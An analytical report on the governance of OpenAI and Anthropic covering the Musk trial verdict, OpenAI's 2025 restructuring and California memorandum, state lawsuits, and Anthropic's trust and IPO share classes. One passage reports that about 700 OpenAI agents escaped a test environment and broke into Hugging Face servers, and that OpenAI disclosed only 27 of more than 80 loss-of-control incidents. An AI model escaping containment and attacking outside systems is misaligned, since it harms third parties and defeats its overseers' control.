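Each claim had a legal time limit, and the jury had to decide whether the harm Musk complained of occurred before the cut-off date. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off was 5 August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, three years before Musk filed the federal suit, and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment, two years before he filed. For the third claim, it was 14 November 2021, three years before he added Microsoft to the case.

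OpenAI argued that the limitations period had started long before any of these dates, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the company set up and publicly announced its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. He said he realised this in late 2022. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the point herself because it depended on disputed facts.

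Musk's answer on timing is stronger than the quick verdict suggests. The nonprofit kept control in 2019 and would receive everything above the caps, so a donor could have accepted the new company, as Hedley and colleagues do, and objected only to what came later.

Musk's answer to the charge that he sued too late was hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If the nonprofit form was one of the terms of his gifts, OpenAI openly broke that term in 2019, and he had until 2022 to sue over it. To win on timing, he had to treat OpenAI's first for-profit company as tolerable, which made the term look less fundamental.

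Other people who accuse an organisation of slowly leaving its mission will face the same difficulty. Early on they have little to complain about, because each step is small and comes with safeguards. By the time the change is large enough to justify a lawsuit, the step that began it may be too old to sue over.

Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the jury's finding, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", she said, adding that this was why she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it alleged that the company had aided a breach that Musk was too late to prove. The jury therefore did not decide whether the gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Musk had unclean hands.

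### The competing accounts and the appeal

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury's decision was substantive. He said the jury had found that Musk deliberately held back his claims so he could later use them against a rival he could not beat commercially. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when they had done so.

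Musk and Savitt both went beyond what the jury had decided. The jury did find more than a clerical error, because to rule against Musk it had to reject his claim that he learned of the breach only in late 2022. But its answers did not address his motives, and it never reached the question of unclean hands, which was the closest to Savitt's description. Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he then said how the ruling would have gone. Jurors could have voted as they did while believing that OpenAI had betrayed its donors in 2019, or that there had never been anything to betray. Savitt also acknowledged, according to Local News Matters, that the decision did not settle whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

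The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk called the judge a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". His own side had agreed a month earlier to a jury that would only advise her. He also warned that the case would create "a precedent to loot charities". A ruling that a donor sued too late doesn't permit anyone to loot a charity, and attorneys general can still act, but it does give donors a reason to sue promptly.

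The trial may still have harmed OpenAI. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, said that the company had won but that the worst documentary evidence about its governance was now permanently public. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would probably never have read Brockman's journal.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His appeal is difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the judge herself suggested that it would be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). A losing party also normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, and this trial covered only three of Musk's claims. Molo said he would ask the judge for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest.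 She had promised a short written ruling on the dismissal, but her reasons are known mainly from what she said in court that day.

Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase on the claims the judge had set aside. On 10 July Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, described an order from Gonzalez Rogers that could lead the court to consider those claims, though she had been sceptical of them. No decision on the charity appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026. If the antitrust claims go ahead first, the court will next hear Musk's complaint about OpenAI as a competitor while the dispute over its founding promise is still on appeal.

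## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring and the terms two states set

Musk could bring a charity claim because he had given OpenAI money. Most people who thought OpenAI was abandoning its mission had no claim of their own, but they could oppose the plan it proposed in December 2024. Under that plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", as the Not For Private Gain letter quotes it. The nonprofit would give up control, take shares in the company and hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

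Opponents could not block the plan themselves, so they appealed to a court and state officials who could. Twelve former OpenAI employees gave a federal court their view of the case in an amicus brief, a filing by people who are not parties to it, according to AgileAIDev. Others wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets. The best-known appeal, the Not For Private Gain letter of April 2025, had more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune.

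### Control as a promise

The Not For Private Gain letter argued that nonprofit control was part of what OpenAI had promised, and it relied mainly on Altman's words. In 2017 he had explained that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In May 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed the safeguards, starting with the nonprofit's full control of the business. The letter asked why safeguards that were important to the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024.

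They also argued that the nonprofit's directors owed a legal duty to the public, which the two attorneys general could enforce. If control passed to a PBC, they said, that duty would no longer cover the people running the business. Nisan Stiennon, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2020, said in the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* that the nonprofit's duty to humanity "precludes giving up that control".

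Altman's statements are fairly weak evidence of a promise never to change the structure. He was praising an arrangement, and OpenAI had already changed its structure once, in 2019. But the argument doesn't depend on such a promise. The nonprofit's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and controlling a leading AI lab is about the most direct way to do that. Directors who give up that control should have to show that they are getting something that serves the purpose better, which no amount of money could do, according to the letter.

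Other campaigners, including EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian labour, philanthropic and civic groups, used the same mission to make quite different demands. In April 2025 a coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-maker, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI, establish the full value of its charitable assets and move them to independent nonprofits, according to the foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent that September, calling the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" and asking the states to dissolve it.

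These campaigners disagreed about whether the nonprofit still had any real control. If it did, keeping it in charge protected the mission, but Public Citizen believed the company had effectively fired the nonprofit's board in November 2023, which would make that control a formality. Public Citizen also pointed out that Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was essential, and that by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. The reversal proves little by itself, since a nonprofit could sincerely hold either view. It is harder to explain why the nonprofit's board showed no public sign of disagreeing with the company.

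### The case for a richer nonprofit

OpenAI replied that the mission needed money. On this view, control of a lab does humanity little good if the lab can't pay for computing power. In its letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its structure so that AI's breakthroughs would benefit "the most people possible" despite intense competition. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the first report on the letter, concluded that the company feared anything that slowed its fundraising. It had reason to, because SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made half of its $40 billion commitment conditional on OpenAI lifting the caps on investors' profits by early 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

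OpenAI also presented the nonprofit itself as a beneficiary. In the preamble to its later agreement with California, it anticipated a nonprofit with "the potential to be one of the largest nonprofits in the world".

Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on all investors' and employees' returns added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would get only the profit beyond the first $1 trillion. With the 26% stake it received, it gets 26% of all profit. The two arrangements are worth the same if total profit is about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the old structure would give the nonprofit $4 trillion and the new one $1.3 trillion.

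The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's most valuable companies, and much worse off if it builds the technology its founders had in mind. A cautious trustee might still prefer the shares, because the nonprofit can sell them and spend the money now. But health care grants would not help make AGI safe, and safety was a large part of the reason for having a nonprofit in charge.

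### The deal of October 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the restructuring, says the two attorneys general had rejected that plan (80,000 Hours, *OpenAI*, 2025). Not for Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. OpenAI still meant to remove the profit caps. In September it announced the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen objected that the fair price was at least the difference between OpenAI's value with the caps and without them, which might be more than $100 billion.

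OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, worth roughly $130 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, worth $135 billion according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors.

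The letter of April 2025 had listed six safeguards at risk, and the final deal treated them very unevenly.

| Safeguard | Under the December 2024 plan, according to the letter | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Lost | Kept for safety and security decisions |
| Directors owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Lost | Kept for the nonprofit's directors |
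| Caps on investors' profits | Reportedly lost | Lost |
| Majority of independent directors | Unclear | Kept, with the company's board judging who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default | Exclusive nonprofit control lost |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Unclear | The Charter stays published |

Whitmer called the loss of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI "poignant". The Not for Private Gain campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". California Attorney General Bonta was more satisfied. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

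### What the California memorandum requires

The concessions Bonta obtained are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he and the nonprofit concluded on 27 October 2025. Many of its 28 clauses are "representations", statements by OpenAI about how the new structure would work. OpenAI also agreed to them, and in return Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta could ask the court to order compliance, or argue that his promise had lapsed, because it depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

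Clause 3 binds the company and the nonprofit to the same mission but doesn't freeze its wording. The nonprofit's mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which settles the mission on the day of the deal but not ten years later. Clause 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company changes its mission.

Clause 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The quoted words describe the document, and it is doubtful that a court would treat them as an order to obey it. In Not for Private Gain (2026), the campaigners read the clause more broadly, as a requirement to adopt the Charter's principles. The words "will use" give them an argument. But while a judge could easily order OpenAI to put the Charter back on its website if it were removed, it is hard to imagine one ordering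 the company to stop competing with Anthropic based on a subordinate clause.

Clause 8 gives the mission its strongest protection. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, which overrides the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. The company's certificate of incorporation must include this rule, so it also binds the directors under company law.

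The clause has two weaknesses. First, the memorandum doesn't define what counts as a safety or security issue, and the campaigners complain that OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it interprets the term. A decision to train a larger model, for example, could be a commercial question, a safety question or both. Second, the clause regulates what directors consider, which outsiders seldom learn. A director who wanted to release a model quickly wouldn't have to mention profit, because the Charter's aim of staying at the cutting edge offers a mission-based reason.

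Clauses 9 to 11 make the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee responsible for checking safety. A contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, according to Not for Private Gain. However, the nonprofit could later reduce the committee's powers, because clause 11 only requires it to notify the attorney general before any material change to them.

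Under clause 13, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs to support the mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This right would be powerful if the nonprofit were willing to use it, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board.

Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward its mission. This is stricter than Delaware's default for PBCs, but the memorandum doesn't specify the contents, so OpenAI could comply by publishing a promotional account of its good works. Before the first report was due in autumn 2026, Not for Private Gain listed eight topics for it to cover, including how the safety committee had used its authority and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist clause.

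Clause 19 deals with the promise the campaigners cared about most. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. A change to the nonprofit's mission is not on the list, but because the two missions have to match, it would force a change to the company's mission, which does require notice.

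The memorandum entitles the attorney general to three weeks' warning of the change, but the attorney general would still have to persuade a court to stop it. Clause 2 leaves the decision to give up the Class N shares, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. The directors can therefore choose whether to keep the nonprofit control that the memorandum supposedly promised.

Other clauses require very little of OpenAI. It will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and have "robust" governance guidelines. A breach of either clause would be difficult to prove, because almost any measure or guideline would satisfy the wording.

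### Delaware's terms

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025). The campaigners counted 20 concessions across the two states' documents and credit both attorneys general with negotiating the safety committee's power to stop a deployment.

The main difference is that OpenAI signed an agreement with California, which names a court for disputes, while Delaware's attorney general only issued a statement that she would not oppose the deal. That makes California's terms easier to enforce as a contract. But Delaware law defines the duties of OpenAI's directors, and the California memorandum itself refers to that law when describing what they owe the mission. An attorney general trying to show that the directors had neglected the mission altogether would have a more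 natural case under Delaware law than under most of the memorandum's clauses.

### The first year under the agreement

EyesOnOpenAI (2026) wrote to Bonta on 6 May 2026, during the Musk trial, and asked him to revisit the deal. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest. Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition, said evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts when it sought Bonta's approval. This allegation matters because Bonta's promise not to object depended on complete information and on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit.

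The trial evidence the coalition cited, such as Altman's texts with Microsoft executives about the composition of the board, is more relevant to governance than to price. The nonprofit's stake had also grown, to close to $200 billion by September 2026. That doesn't settle whether the deal was fair, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps, and the boom that raised the value of its shares may have raised the value of that claim even more. The coalition's members include charities and foundations of the kind that might receive or distribute the money if Bonta moved it elsewhere, but the coalition's question about the valuation is still reasonable.

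In *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, campaigners judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who was not also on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of its 11 directors serve on both boards. The campaigners also wrote that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. This overstates clause 13, which requires the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs but doesn't require the nonprofit to ask for it. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

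These arrangements faced their most serious test in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign's review, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

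Each of these decisions looks like a safety and security issue under clause 8. It is unknown whether directors considered only the mission, or whether anyone told the safety committee. The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. But its broader remit includes "model development", so it could have intervened if it had known. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

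### The Florida and California lawsuits

Two states have since sued OpenAI, and neither has based its case on the memorandum. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed first, on 1 June 2026. His suit mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including teenagers, and advertising that allegedly hid the product's dangers. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

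Florida Attorney General Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's mission from 2015, when it promised to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," and says the promise lasted until March 2019. He also quotes Brockman's journal as evidence that executives were planning for profit in 2017. He uses this history to support the allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, but it isn't one of his legal claims. He reports that the restructuring ended the profit caps but doesn't mention the concessions that California and Delaware obtained.

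Uthmeier relies on the mission more directly in two other places. He argues that a Florida court has authority over the Foundation because the Foundation sets OpenAI's "safety mission" and governs the companies below it. He also treats the current mission as marketing, quoting OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a campaign to present ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy. This use of a mission statement is unusual and perhaps promising, because a state doesn't need to prove a charitable trust if it can show that a company used its mission to sell a product and misled its customers.

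Bonta filed his suit on 16 November 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the Foundation and the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also alleges OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

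In his introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, and he says that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The introduction does not mention OpenAI's broader mission or the memorandum, and the title page does not cite the charity law under which he had supervised the restructuring a year earlier.

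He probably had good practical reasons for this choice. A court can more easily compare a claim about monitoring with what OpenAI actually monitored than decide whether OpenAI's conduct served all of humanity. To use clause 8, he would need evidence of what directors had considered, and he says OpenAI has been withholding far more basic information. The Unfair Competition Law also provides penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, but they could owe far more if it counted each customer misled.

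Still, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he proves that this shaped the board's decisions on safety, he will also have much of the evidence for a breach of clause 8. He reserved all his other rights in the memorandum, so the present suit doesn't prevent him from claiming that breach later.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other groups, with Whitmer among their lawyers, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses under the same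 law, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Two of the campaign's participants had thus moved from relying on a charity's promises, which only OpenAI had made, to relying on a law that covers all five companies regardless of their founding statements.

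## Anthropic's founding purpose, its investors and its share sale

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has supervised its structure the way those of California and Delaware supervised OpenAI's. Critics still quote its early statements against it, partly because its founding story is an appeal to OpenAI's mission. In the usual version, a group of employees left OpenAI because it had abandoned its principles, and started a company that would uphold those principles. Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* that the group felt OpenAI "had gone astray", and that Microsoft's billions and OpenAI's move to closed technology prompted them to leave.

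Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products, and pointed out that he had helped to build GPT-3 and commercialise it. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, in a way that earned trust. He had come to think it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", so the group left to pursue its own.

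The dates support Amodei on Microsoft, which had announced an investment of only $1 billion by then. But he runs a company that sells AI and has taken money from Amazon and Google, so he has a reason not to blame commerce for the split. If the press version is right, Anthropic's founders left in protest at something they later did themselves. In Amodei's version, they promised only to do the same thing more carefully than OpenAI, which is much harder to check.

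### The purpose clause and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In 2023 its certificate of incorporation stated that its purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, words this purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's benefit in the long term.

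Anthropic's founding purpose includes building advanced AI. OpenAI could in principle serve its mission by stepping aside for another lab, but Anthropic's directors would find it harder to defend stopping as a way to "develop and maintain" AI. The main limit on the directors is the word "responsible", which the clause doesn't define.

Anthropic has also stated its mission more loosely. When it announced a new trustee, it described the mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", which specifies an outcome but not who builds the technology. That wording better supports a critic who thinks Anthropic should slow down, but only the clause in the certificate binds the directors.

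The company's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the Trust, Class T, when it closed a funding round in 2023. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trustees elect and remove directors. They began with one of five board seats, and their share was to grow to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The Trust now elects directors to four of the board's seven seats.

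Four trustees were serving in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The rules that keep trustees from owning a stake in the company evidently don't stop them from taking a job there, though his move doesn't show that he had been lenient as a trustee.

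In its filing, Anthropic put AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of the four trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, but they need some knowledge of AI safety to recognise which candidates would stand up to management on a safety question.

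The trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the certificate as it stood before the filing and found that nobody could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The other way to change the Trust is through the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, but it did not say how large.

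The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, though the trustees could have filled it at any time. That left six directors, three of whom the Trust had chosen. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for about five months Amodei and the other two directors could have outvoted the Trust's three.

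### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

The first early statement that critics used against Anthropic was about the capability of its models. In a March 2023 account of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, meaning those beyond what other labs had shown. It gave the example of the first version of Claude, which it held back in 2022 and released only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

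A year later, on 4 March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that Opus, the strongest version, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Users of LessWrong asked whether the company had broken a promise. The best evidence of such a promise came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, who said he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

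Anthropic's public document described a general practice about publishing research and an aim to be thoughtful, neither of which rules out releasing the best model on the market. In the same document, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, which would require the company to build them. A month after publishing it, Anthropic was giving potential investors a quite different message. In a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch, it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

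So anyone who read the news in April 2023 had good reason not to rely on Anthropic's restraint. People who joined or funded the company before then, based on private conversations, have a stronger complaint. But they have no document to quote, which is perhaps why the dispute never got past conflicting recollections.

Anthropic had two defences. The first was that Claude 3 hadn't moved the frontier much, since Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the launch announcement that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. This was reasonable in March 2024, but it would hold only until Anthropic took a clear lead. The second was Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a lab at the frontier adopts good safety practices and its competitors feel pressure to copy them.

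The second defence has some support, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities within a year of Anthropic's first one. But a strong competitor also gives other labs a reason to hurry, and Anthropic would have to show that its influence on their safety practices outweighs that pressure. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

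Anthropic's description of its business no longer includes whatever restraint remained in 2024. Mowshowitz read the 2026 filing as making "closing the loop", in which AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, the core of the business plan. According to his summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic soon departed from other earlier positions in order to stay at the frontier. In July 2025 Wired published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. In 2024 Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, and Amodei had argued in an essay that democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI and keep it from authoritarian governments. He acknowledged in the memo that the investments would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it", he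 wrote.

He argued that the Gulf had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He said his earlier warnings were about handing authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, such as large data centres on their territory, whereas a purely financial investor would get a return but no say in how the company was run. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

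That distinction is a fair reading of what he had written before. His essay urges democracies to control chips and data centres, which doesn't obviously rule out selling a minority stake to a sovereign wealth fund. The certificate of incorporation doesn't obviously forbid such a sale either, since it doesn't mention authoritarian states. Critics were therefore holding Anthropic to its chief executive's opinions rather than to a founding text.

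The memo is weaker where it claims that a passive investor has no influence. Amodei himself wrote that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give investors soft power over the company, as Pfeffer and Salancik's theory also predicts. He planned to take what he could get without conditions and hold firm if investors asked for more. That resolution is a poor safeguard, because the company will have to keep it when it most needs the money.

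Anthropic accepted money from the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, in its $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In hindsight, the case that it had no alternative looks mixed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it, which does not suggest it was desperate for money. But he also put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company that has promised to spend that much can't easily be selective about investors.

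### The limits on military use

In February 2026 Anthropic faced pressure from a democratic government instead. It had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Landymore reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not loosen its safeguards, the department would either cut it off and declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to hand over its technology.

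Anthropic refused, and the department went ahead with the designation. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research page.

The founding purpose seems to have played little part in the argument. Amodei defended the refusal by saying that some uses of AI would undermine democratic values and that others were beyond what current models could do reliably. He could have cited the purpose clause, but it is so broad that it would not have helped either side much in a dispute about two specific uses of a product. Hegseth's side could have cited it too, since helping a democracy defend itself is easy to describe as a long-term benefit to humanity.

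The episode is better evidence about Anthropic's conduct. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test of a public benefit comes when it "becomes costly". In this case Anthropic risked losing a contract and being given a damaging label, and didn't give way. Landymore thought the company's record that week was worse than this suggests, because it weakened its safety policy on the day Hegseth met Amodei.

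### The share classes in the October filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq. It expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The filing divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which almost completely separate financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
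|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
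| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Public investors can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve giving it to the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic justifies the change by appealing to its mission, writing in the filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

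The seven founders who will control Anthropic are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic has also called a co-founder, isn't one of them. When asked about this, the company said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder, according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

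### Whether the structure protects the purpose or the founders

The first argument that Anthropic's governance structure protects its purpose concerns takeovers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors may consider factors other than price, and a bidder could buy every Class A share without winning a vote.

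The wording of the purpose is also hard to change. Under Delaware law, a company's board must propose any change to its certificate of incorporation, and its shareholders must approve it. The Trust picks most of Anthropic's board and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes, so neither can rewrite the clause if the other objects. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit can approve a change to the company's mission by itself if it gives California's attorney general advance notice.

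The founders' finances count in their favour too. Lichtenberg reported that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Together the seven founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic, and would own about 2% after keeping their pledges. A stake that small should make it easier for them to accept a costly safety decision. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, though, each would still have about $4 billion, and the pledge does not reduce their votes.

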